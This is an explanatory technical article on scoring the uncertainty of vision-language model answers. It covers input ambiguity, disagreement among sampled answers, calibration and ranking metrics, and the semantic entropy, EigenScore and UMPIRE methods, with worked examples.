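# Predicting whether a vision-language model's answer is correct by combining input ambiguity and disagreement among sampled answers

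## The problem and the two kinds of uncertainty

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, a user might give it a photograph of a baseball player and ask, "What team is the player from?" Wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones, so a user who cannot check the picture has little way to tell which is which. Researchers try to give each answer an uncertainty score that is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Some methods compute this score from two measurements: how ambiguous the image and question are, and how much the model's answers differ when it is asked the same question many times.

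### How a VLM produces an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose design many later models use. It joins an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small trainable connector.

The image encoder comes from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it together with a text encoder on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding. For a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ matching pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched combinations. Images and texts about the same thing therefore end up close to each other. However, each input gets only one vector,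 so a blurred photograph's embedding is just as definite as a sharp one's.

LLaVA uses the image half of CLIP. If $g(X_v)$ stands for the features that the encoder extracts from image $X_v$, the connector in the original model is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot g(X_v)$$

The vectors in $H_v$ have the same length as the language model's word embeddings, so the language model can process them as if they were words. LLaVA-1.5, the successor released later the same year (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), uses a two-layer network as the connector and images of 336 by 336 pixels. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that one image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and that the connector expands each vector to 5,120 numbers. The language model's own embedding layer converts the question into vectors, and CLIP's text encoder is not used in answering.

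The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image $v$, the question $q$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $a$ of $L$ tokens is the product

$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Software that always picks the most probable token gives practically the same answer every time. When it instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the answers vary, because an early draw can change the rest of the answer. In *FUSE*, a method for combining ambiguity and disagreement, Zhang and Carlone (2026) show five answers that LLaVA-1.5 gave, with the same weights each time, to "What base is this guy on?": "Second", "First", "Catching", "Second" and "Throwing".

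### Why the probability of the tokens is a poor guide

The product above already gives every answer a probability, so the uncertainty score needing the least extra computation would be one minus that probability. Zhang and Carlone's examples show two ways this score misleads. Asked about the baseball player's team, LLaVA-1.5 answered "New york yankees" once and "Yankees" and "New york" twice each. If "New york" counts as naming the team, all five answers agree, yet the average probability per token was only 0.55. The model has to divide its probability between the wordings. Suppose it gave "Yankees" and "New york" 0.4 each and the full name 0.2. No wording would have a probability above 0.4, even though their shared meaning would have a probability of 1. Averaging over tokens removes the plain product's penalty on long answers, but it does not correct for this split.

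The opposite failure occurs with a photograph of a Junkers Ju 52/3m and the question "What year was this plane made?" The model answered "1940" with an average token probability of 0.79. Zhang and Carlone date the aircraft to 1930 and report the dataset's label as 1945, so the answer is wrong by either date. Ranking answers by token probability would place this wrong answer well above the baseball team answer. Two hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that token probability measures how predictable a string of text is rather than whether it is true of the picture.

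### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the standard definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the observations, such as camera sensor noise, and collecting more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model weights are right, and enough data can remove it.

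*The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (Liu, Wang and He, 2025) illustrates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with numbers in an image. If a photograph shows a 42 and a 15 and the question asks for "the number", a model's uncertainty between 42 and 15 is aleatoric, because both answers are valid and no amount of learning would settle the choice. If the photograph shows only the 42 and the model is uncertain between 42 and 40, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the digits are legible and a better model would read them correctly.

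Kendall and Gal measured the two quantities separately. Their network predicts a value $\hat{y}$ for each pixel (its depth, for instance) together with a noise variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$. They ran it $T$ times on the same image, each time with a different random selection of its units switched off, a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout. The total variance is then approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \left[ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{y}_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{y}_t\Big)^2 \right] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \hat{\sigma}_t^2$$

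The bracketed term is the epistemic part, which measures how far the predictions move when the network changes. The last term is the aleatoric part, which averages the predicted noise. The results of the depth experiments fit the definitions. Training on all of the Make3D dataset instead of a quarter of it reduced the epistemic variance from 7.73 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely moved, from 0.506 to 0.485. Testing the network trained on the full dataset on indoor scenes from another dataset raised the epistemic variance to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance stayed low, at 0.461.

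VLM methods mostly keep the weights fixed and sample answers instead, and there the separation is much less clean. Liu, Wang and He make this precise with entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over the possible answers. If $P(\text{correct})$ is the total probability of all valid answers, then

$$\text{entropy} = \text{epistemic entropy} + P(\text{correct}) \times \text{aleatoric entropy}$$

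Epistemic entropy treats all the valid answers as one outcome and each invalid answer as another. Aleatoric entropy is the entropy among the valid answers alone. Take two imaginary models that look at the photograph with both numbers:

| | "42" (valid) | "15" (valid) | "40" (invalid) | "16" (invalid) | Chance of an invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
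| Model B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both models have a total entropy of 1.19 (in natural logarithms) because the same four probabilities occur in each row. The epistemic part is 0.64 for model A and 0.94 for model B. A score based only on the spread of answers would be the same for both models, although B is wrong two and a half times as often. Computing the split requires a list of the valid answers, so it can be used to analyze results afterward but not as the score itself.

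Researchers disagree about which measurement captures which kind of uncertainty. Zhang and Carlone treat the spread of sampled answers as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and the vagueness of the input's embeddings as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. In the entropy formula above, however, the spread of answers includes both kinds.

### The goal, and what each signal misses

Write $u$ for the score of one answer, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The goal is

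$$P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid u) \approx u$$

which Zhang and Carlone state in mirror form, with the probability of a correct answer close to $1 - u$. Among all answers with a score near 0.2, about one in five should be wrong. The equation is not sufficient by itself. If a model errs on a fifth of its questions, a constant score of 0.2 fulfils it perfectly and is no help at all in deciding which answers to trust, so a useful score must also differ between questions.

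Disagreement among sampled answers misses the errors that a model repeats. Some of these errors come from answer patterns the model learned in training. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in an earlier question-answering dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image gave 87% accuracy. A model that has learned these patterns may well answer "tennis" every time to a photograph too blurred to show any sport. Because its answers agree, only a measurement of the image itself would reveal the uncertainty.

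A measure of input ambiguity misses errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, the model may never have learned an aircraft's date, even if the photograph is sharp and the question about its year is clear. More generally, Kendall and Gal note that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples unlike the training data.

Combining the two measurements has limits. When the input is clear and the model repeats one false answer, both measurements are low, and so is any sensible combination of them. FUSE gave the "1940" answer a normalised score of 0.03. The two signals may also overlap more than their definitions imply. Kendall and Gal modelled each kind of uncertainty alone and found that both ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way. They suspected that when a network models only one kind, its estimate of that kind compensates for the missing one.

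How strongly ambiguity predicts error also depends on which answers the grader accepts. Liu and colleagues, who supplied the two-number photograph above, argue that only epistemic uncertainty reflects a model's confidence, because hesitating between two valid answers doesn't indicate ignorance. That is right if the grader accepts both answers. If the answer key lists only 42, a model that reads both numbers perfectly and picks one at random will be marked wrong half the time, so the question's ambiguity predicts error very well.

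### The datasets

Experiments on these scores rely heavily on three visual question-answering datasets. VQAv2, from Goyal and colleagues, contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs with ten human answers each, and it matches most questions with two similar images that have different answers. OK-VQA asks questions that require knowledge beyond the picture. AdVQA is an adversarial benchmark meant to test how robust question-answering models are.

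Ambiguous labels and overlap with training data affect what an uncertainty score can achieve on VQAv2 and OK-VQA. For about 9% of the questions in VQAv2, the most common answer was the same for the second image as for the first, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to disagreement between people or to workers' mistakes in choosing the image. Liu and colleagues list both VQAv2 and OK-VQA in LLaVA-1.5's training data, and the larger version of the model, with 13 billion weights, scores 80.0 on VQAv2. Because the model was trained on similar questions, gaps in its knowledge probably show up less on these datasets than they would on unfamiliar material.

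### From 2017 to 2026

Kendall and Gal built on work by Gal and Ghahramani, who in 2016 interpreted dropout at test time as approximate Bayesian inference. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which train several networks independently and compare their predictions. The same year, Guo and colleagues showed that a simple correction after training can align a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. Using many versions of a network takes a lot of computation. Kendall and Gal reported that 50 dropout samples often made prediction 50 times slower, on networks far smaller than today's VLMs.

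Work on language models shifted from measuring uncertainty in the model's weights to measuring it in the model's answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's semantic entropy (2023) groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, so the Yankees' three names count as one answer. Chen and colleagues' EigenScore (2024) uses the answers' embeddings instead of groups. It is the log-determinant of the embeddings' covariance, which grows as the answers spread out. Lau and colleagues' UMPIRE (2025) applies a similar measure to models that take images and gives more weight to answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

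Separate work addressed ambiguity in the input. Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) and Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler (2025) added components to frozen encoders such as CLIP to turn each embedding into a probability distribution, which can be wider for a vague image or sentence than for a clear one. FUSE (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) estimates ambiguity from distributions of this type and updates that estimate with a measure of disagreement similar to UMPIRE's.

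## How an uncertainty score is tested

A good uncertainty score gives wrong answers higher values than correct ones (discrimination), and its values match observed error rates (calibration). A score can have either property without the other, so researchers measure them separately. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) requires both.

An invented example of ten questions is enough to work through the common measures. The model answers six of the ten correctly, and the answers have these scores:

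| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | correct | correct | wrong | correct | correct | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |

### How well the score ranks answers

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. The example has four wrong answers and six correct ones, which make 24 pairs. The wrong answers at 0.80 and 0.95 score higher than all six correct answers, the one at 0.55 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.15 scores higher than two. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. A score with no information about correctness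 would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The ROC curve describes a system that flags every answer scoring above some threshold as doubtful. Its true positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so papers often also report the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. In the example, a false positive limit of 10% allows no false alarms, because flagging even one of the six correct answers gives a rate of 17%. The system can then flag only the answers scored 0.80 and 0.95, which are two of the four errors. With a limit of 20%, it can accept the false alarm at 0.70 and catch three of the four errors.

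A score with a high AUROC can still detect only a small share of errors when the false positive rate must be very low. Lau and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for their own score on VQAv2. It detects 63% of the errors at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 23% at a rate of 1%.

### Whether the values match the error rate

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average score with the observed error rate. Because each answer is either right or wrong, an error rate only exists for a group of answers, so the calculation sorts the $N$ answers into bins by score. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with average score $\bar{u}_b$ and error rate $e_b$, then

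$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \lvert \bar{u}_b - e_b \rvert$$

The scores are split at 0.5 into two bins of equal width. The lower bin holds six answers with an average score of 0.208, and one of the six is wrong, an error rate of 0.167. The upper bin holds four answers with an average score of 0.75, and three of the four are wrong, an error rate of 0.75. The gaps between average score and error rate are 0.042 and 0. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.042 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.025.

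Squaring every score keeps the order and therefore leaves AUROC at 0.79, but it moves the scores away from the error rates. The lower bin now holds eight answers with an average score of 0.145 and an error rate of 0.25. The upper bin holds two answers with an average score of 0.77, both wrong, and the ECE rises to 0.13. If every question instead gets a constant score of 0.4, the unhelpful case described earlier, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is zero, but AUROC drops to 0.5.

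A useless model can reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, and several recent papers object to ECE on this ground, including *JUCAL* (2026) and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) misstates the flaw by claiming that a perfectly calibrated model does not necessarily minimize ECE. With enough data, such a model does reach the minimum of zero.

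### How much the bins matter

The ECE of the example is 0.025 with two equal-width bins, 0.215 with five, and 0.315 with ten. It also depends on how scores on the border between two bins are assigned. With five bins, the scores 0.20 and 0.80 lie exactly on borders, and counting them in the lower bin instead of the upper one reduces the ECE from 0.215 to 0.135.

Small bins inflate ECE because the error rate of a few answers is noisy, and taking the absolute value turns noise in either direction into a positive gap. Larger datasets reduce this effect but don't remove it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of one set of confidences with five binning rules and got values from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.156 with twenty. Two recalibrated versions had lower ECE than the original, and the three ranked in the same order under every rule. *Rescaling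 confidence* (2026) found relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The model's stated confidences cluster on a few values such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's border can move many answers into a different bin.

Researchers have proposed various rules for choosing bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the same number of answers in each bin and sets the number of bins by a formula, which gives 11 for 1,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence from bin to bin. None of these rules is standard, so ECE values computed with different bins are not comparable.

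The size of the dataset also affects how reliable the ECE is. Lau and colleagues mostly use 50 equal-sized bins, which would leave nine answers per bin on VQA-RAD, a set of 450 questions about radiology images. In a bin where the true error rate is one half, the observed rate would differ from it by about 0.13 on average through chance alone. The ECE of 0.104 they report for UMPIRE on this dataset could therefore be largely noise.

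### Correlation between score and error

Some papers also report a calibration correlation. Lau and colleagues sort the answers into equal-sized bins and compute the Pearson correlation between each bin's highest score and its error rate. Zhang and Carlone use each bin's average score instead and also report the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks.

The Pearson version measures whether error rises in a straight line with the score, not whether the two are equal, despite its name. With five bins of two answers each, the example has a correlation of 0.75. Dividing every score by ten leaves the correlation at 0.75, although the scores now average 0.04 and 40% of the answers are wrong. Squaring the scores raises the correlation to 0.82 but makes calibration worse. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the measure tests linearity. In their results, EigenScore, which measures how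 widely the answers' embeddings spread, has a correlation of 0.89 on AdVQA and an ECE of 0.217. An entropy score normalized for answer length has a lower correlation on VQAv2, 0.63, but is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.055.

Binning also makes the correlation look much stronger than it is for single questions. UMPIRE's correlation on VQAv2 is 0.945 with bins and 0.517 without them. The lower figure doesn't mean the method failed, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't come close to 1 unless the score indicates near certainty about every answer. But binning can change which method ranks higher. On VQAv2, EigenScore's correlation is slightly lower than UMPIRE's with bins (0.939) and slightly higher without them (0.530).

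### Answering only some of the questions

In selective answering, a system answers only when the score is below a threshold. Coverage at 20% risk is the largest share of questions it can answer with at most 20% of its answers wrong. In the example, a system that answers the six questions with the lowest scores makes one error, a rate of 17%. Answering the seventh raises the error rate to 29%, and the rate stays above 20% as the system answers more, so the coverage is 0.6.

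Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, derive the best possible value. A perfect ranking lets the system answer every question it gets right, a share $a$ of the total, and then add errors until they make up a share $r$ of the answers. The coverage is then

$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

or 1 if the fraction exceeds 1. For the example this gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, although with only ten questions the system has to stop at 0.7. Across twelve VLMs, Seifi and colleagues found that the best methods reached coverages of 0.36 to 0.65, depending on the length of the answers, where perfect ranking would have allowed 0.70 to 0.86.

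Coverage is more informative when compared with this ceiling, because coverage alone depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that is right more than 80% of the time can answer every question and stay within a 20% risk limit, even if its uncertainty score is useless. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the twelve models averaged 85% accuracy, a score with an AUROC of only 0.59 reached a coverage of 0.90. On MMMU, a harder benchmark with an average accuracy of 46%, no method exceeded a coverage of 0.20.

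The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) also depends on the model's accuracy. It is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are rejected step by step, starting from the full set. In the example, averaging over the ten steps from ten answers down to one gives 0.78. Rejecting at random would give 0.60, the model's plain accuracy, and perfect ranking would give 0.89. But with a model that is 90% accurate, rejecting at random would give 0.90. In the UMPIRE experiments, a method based on rephrased questions has an AUROC of 0.75 and an AURAC of 0.935 on VQAv2. UMPIRE has a higher AUROC, 0.82, on the mathematical questions of MathVista, but its AURAC is 0.387 because the model gets most of them wrong. AURAC is therefore suitable for comparing uncertainty scores only on the same model and dataset.

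### The Brier score

The Brier score closes the loophole that a constant score exploits in ECE. With $y_i = 1$ for a wrong answer and $0$ for a correct one, it is the mean squared distance between score and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The example has a Brier score of 0.180, against 0.240 for the constant 0.4. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that the best expected result comes from reporting the true probability of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* summarizes work by Ferrer and Ramos showing that every strictly proper rule splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part. If all the answers in group $b$ share one score $u_b$, the split for the Brier score is

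$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(u_b - e_b)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\, e_b(1-e_b)$$

For the constant 0.4, the calibration part on the left is zero and the right-hand part is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Suppose a cruder version of the example's score gives 0.1 to the six answers below 0.5 and 0.9 to the other four. Its calibration part is 0.012 and its right-hand part is 0.158. Its total of 0.170 is lower than the constant's 0.24 because it separates right answers from wrong ones, even though it is slightly miscalibrated.

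The Brier score also depends on the model's accuracy. If a model errs on 5% of questions, giving every answer an uncertainty score of 0.05 yields a Brier score below 0.05. A fair comparison therefore includes the result for this constant score.

The table shows how each measure changes when the ten scores change. ECE uses the two equal-width bins, and the correlation uses five bins of two answers each.

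| Measure | Original scores | Squared | Divided by ten | Constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at 20% risk | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| AURAC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Calibration correlation | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | undefined |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.358 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.354 | 0.240 |

### Turning a raw score into a probability

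Many uncertainty scores do not lie between 0 and 1. A log-determinant, for example, is often negative. Before computing ECE, researchers have to map such a score $v$ to that range. Min-max scaling needs no labels:

$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

Lau and colleagues scale scores using the minimum and maximum from an unlabeled 5% of each dataset. This works if error rises linearly with the score and the sample includes both questions the model almost surely gets right and questions it almost surely gets wrong. The formula doesn't check either condition, and one outlier can distort the result. Min-max scaling the ten example scores gives an ECE of 0.017. If the unlabeled sample also contained a question with a raw score of 1.85, every scaled value would be half as large and the ECE would be 0.19.

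When labels are available, Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(cv+d)})$, choosing $c$ and $d$ so that $p$ predicts the observed errors. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. On the ten example scores, it would assign 0 to the two lowest, 0.25 to the next four, 0.5 to the next two and 1 to the last two. These values are the error rates of the four groups, so calibration on these ten questions would be perfect by construction. Researchers therefore fit the curve on some questions and measure ECE on others.

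An ECE after such scaling partly measures the scaling itself. In Lau and colleagues' experiments on OK-VQA, the method based on rephrased questions had an AUROC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. Its ECE was 0.484 with min-max scaling and 0.017 after Platt scaling on a labeled 20% of the data. UMPIRE, with an AUROC of 0.75 on the same dataset, had an ECE of 0.019 after Platt scaling. Presumably the logistic curve fitted to the weak score was almost flat, so the scaled score was nearly constant, which can produce a low ECE. Over five image datasets, the rephrasing method's average ECE fell from 0.282 with min-max scaling to 0.043 with Platt scaling, while UMPIRE's fell from 0.070 to 0.029. Most of UMPIRE's original advantage in ECE therefore came from being better suited to min-max scaling, which is useful when there are no labels but makes little difference when there are a few hundred.

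Seifi and colleagues found much the same with isotonic regression. They fitted one map per model and method on a mixture of their benchmarks, then applied that map unchanged to each benchmark. Every method then had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, the same as a constant prediction of the error rate. The constant's ECE is above zero probably because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that no single error rate fits them all. The Brier score still differed between methods and ranked them in about the same order as AUROC.

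These results bear on whether calibration or ranking matters more in practice. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment because it does not measure whether the confidence values are meaningful. Seifi and colleagues conclude that safe deployment needs better ranking. Their case is stronger for selective answering, because a few hundred labels can correct the values of a score that ranks well, but no increasing curve can move a confidently wrong answer below correct answers with lower scores. Calibration matters more when a person reads the number, or when errors are more serious on some questions than on others.

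### Deciding which answers are correct

All these measures need every answer to be labeled correct or incorrect. The UMPIRE experiments grade an answer from a separate run at a very low temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable tokens, and use the varied samples only to compute the score. Lau and colleagues and Zhang and Carlone both report their main results with exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer. When a question has several references, Lau and colleagues accept a match with any of them. This makes grading more lenient on ambiguous questions, so ambiguity should predict error less strongly than it would with a single reference.

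Exact match scoring marks the answer "New York Yankees" wrong if the only reference is "Yankees". ROUGE-L gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Here that sequence is one word, which is a third of the answer and all of the reference, and these two fractions combine to a score of 0.5. Whether the answer counts as correct then depends on the cutoff. A judge model can handle such cases better. Seifi and colleagues give GPT-4o the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer matches the reference in meaning.

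Lau and colleagues tried all three rules on 3,000 VQAv2 questions, and UMPIRE beat its rivals under each. The rules have relatively little room to disagree when answers are short. For language models more generally, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that ROUGE, the related measure BLEU, and judge models disagree substantially, and that an author could raise a chosen method's ranking by picking a favorable rule.

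The effect of grading errors on AUROC depends on which answers are misgraded. In the example, marking the correct answer scored 0.05 as wrong lowers AUROC from 0.79 to 0.60, while marking the correct answer scored 0.70 as wrong raises it to 0.88. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyzed this effect with seven correctness rules, four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. It concludes that grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty score make AUROC noisy but leave it unbiased, while errors related to the score distort the ranking of methods. For example, a correctness rule that penalizes long answers can favor uncertainty scores that treat long answers as uncertain.

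"Unbiased" can be true only of the ranking. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labeled wrong that are really correct, and $\beta$ the share labeled correct that are really wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, the expected result is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If a judge mislabels a random 10% of answers and the model errs on 40% of questions, a true AUROC of 0.79 would fall to about 0.73. Every method's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so better methods lose more, but the ranking stays the same.

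*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compared seven uncertainty methods under automated judges of varying quality. Poorer judges lowered the AUROC of the best methods, while the worst methods barely changed or appeared to improve. Under the poorest judges, methods that should have ranked last ranked between second and fourth. Shrinking the differences between methods uniformly cannot reorder them by itself, so either the judges' mistakes were related to the uncertainty scores or the remaining differences were so small that chance decided the order.

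One easy check is to repeat the evaluation using only the answers that two judges label alike. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* did this with 1,028 of its 1,065 items, and the ECE changed only from 0.143 to 0.138 before recalibration and from 0.073 to 0.070 after. The check does not detect mistakes that both judges share.

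## Measuring disagreement among answers with UMPIRE

UMPIRE samples several answers to the same question and combines a measure of how far their embeddings spread with a measure of how low their probabilities are. It builds on semantic entropy and EigenScore, two methods designed for text-only language models.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead of wordings. Their method samples several answers, sorts them into groups that share a meaning, and adds up the probabilities within each group. If $p(c)$ is the total for group $c$, the semantic entropy is

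$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. A smaller language model trained to recognize implication checks both directions. Its input includes the question with each answer, because "Paris" by itself implies nothing about France. On 300 hand-labeled cases, the model was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time for CoQA, which contains questions about a supplied passage.

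Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The three answers have different meanings, so the entropy is 0.94 whether or not answers are grouped by meaning. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the first two form a group with a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Kuhn and colleagues' formula for sampled answers is harder to defend. It averages $-\log p(c)$ over the distinct groups with equal weight, which they call an unbiased estimate of the entropy. For the groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.20, although the entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed 0.69. Averaging over the sampled answers, so that a group counts once for each answer in it, would avoid this error.

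In their experiments with OPT, a language model with 30 billion weights, ten sampled answers to a TriviaQA question had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, and counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the scores were 0.77 and 0.66.

### EigenScore

Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure the spread of the answers' embeddings instead. For each of $K$ sampled answers, they take the embedding of the last token from a middle layer of the model. They then compute

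$$E = \frac{1}{K} \log\det(\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is a $K \times K$ matrix that compares every embedding with every other, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, 0.001 in their experiments. The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which measures how far the embeddings extend in one direction. If all the answers are alike, one eigenvalue is large and the others are close to zero. If the answers differ, more of the eigenvalues are sizable and the determinant grows.

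Chen and colleagues justify the log-determinant as the entropy of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of embeddings. That formula measures distances from the average answer, which their matrix doesn't subtract, so the justification holds only loosely. EigenScore still works as a measure of spread. With the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on CoQA, it had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.748 for a measure of word overlap between answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, the average token probability did slightly better than EigenScore, 0.836 against 0.827.

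### How UMPIRE computes its score

Lau and colleagues keep the log-determinant and add the probabilities of the answers:

1. Sample $k$ answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At each step, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.
2. For each answer, take the embedding from the model's last layer at the token that marks the end of the answer, and scale it to length 1. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $\Phi$.
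3. Compute the probability $p_i$ of each whole answer and give the answer the weight $c_i = \exp(\alpha(1-p_i))$, where $\alpha$ is zero or positive. Less probable answers get larger weights. The weights form the diagonal of a matrix $C$.
4. Compute the score:

$$V = \frac{1}{2k} \log\det\left[ C\,(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I)\,C \right]$$

The entries of $\Phi\Phi^\top$ are the cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings. Its determinant is the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the $k$ embeddings, hence the name semantic volume. Multiplying $\Phi\Phi^\top$ by $C$ on both sides lengthens the edges that belong to improbable answers. The construction comes from determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favor sets whose items are individually strong and different from each other.

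The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the score splits into two parts:

$$\log\det[C A C] = \log\det A + 2\log\det C = \log\det A + 2\alpha\sum_i (1-p_i)$$

with $A = \Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I$. Dividing by $2k$ gives

$$V = U + \alpha Q, \qquad U = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I), \qquad Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

The weights therefore don't interact with the embeddings, and UMPIRE is a weighted sum of two separate scores despite its geometric interpretation. An improbable paraphrase raises $\alpha Q$ exactly as much as an equally improbable answer with a different meaning.

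Lau and colleagues choose $\alpha$ without labels, as the ratio of the median $U$ to the median $Q$ on a sample of questions, so that both terms have about the same size. Vectors of length 1 span a volume of at most 1, so $U$ is practically never positive, while $Q$ is never negative. A valid $\alpha$ is therefore the ratio without its minus sign, which puts a typical score near zero.

### Two answers at an angle

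With two answers whose embeddings form an angle $\theta$, the matrix and its determinant are

$$\Phi\Phi^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det = 1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$$

If two answers are identical, the angle between them is zero, so the box collapses to a line, the determinant is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding $\epsilon$ to the diagonal changes the determinant to $(1+\epsilon)^2 - \cos^2\theta$, which is always positive.

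| Angle | Determinant without $\epsilon$ | $U$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$ | $U$ with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −1.55 | −4.43 |
| 5° | 0.008 | −1.16 | −1.22 |
| 30° | 0.25 | −0.34 | −0.35 |
| 90° | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents an error in the computation and also sets the lowest possible score. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, increasing the angle between embeddings from 0° (identical embeddings) to 5° changes $U$ more than increasing it from 5° to 90°, so a trivial difference in wording can affect the score more than a difference in meaning.

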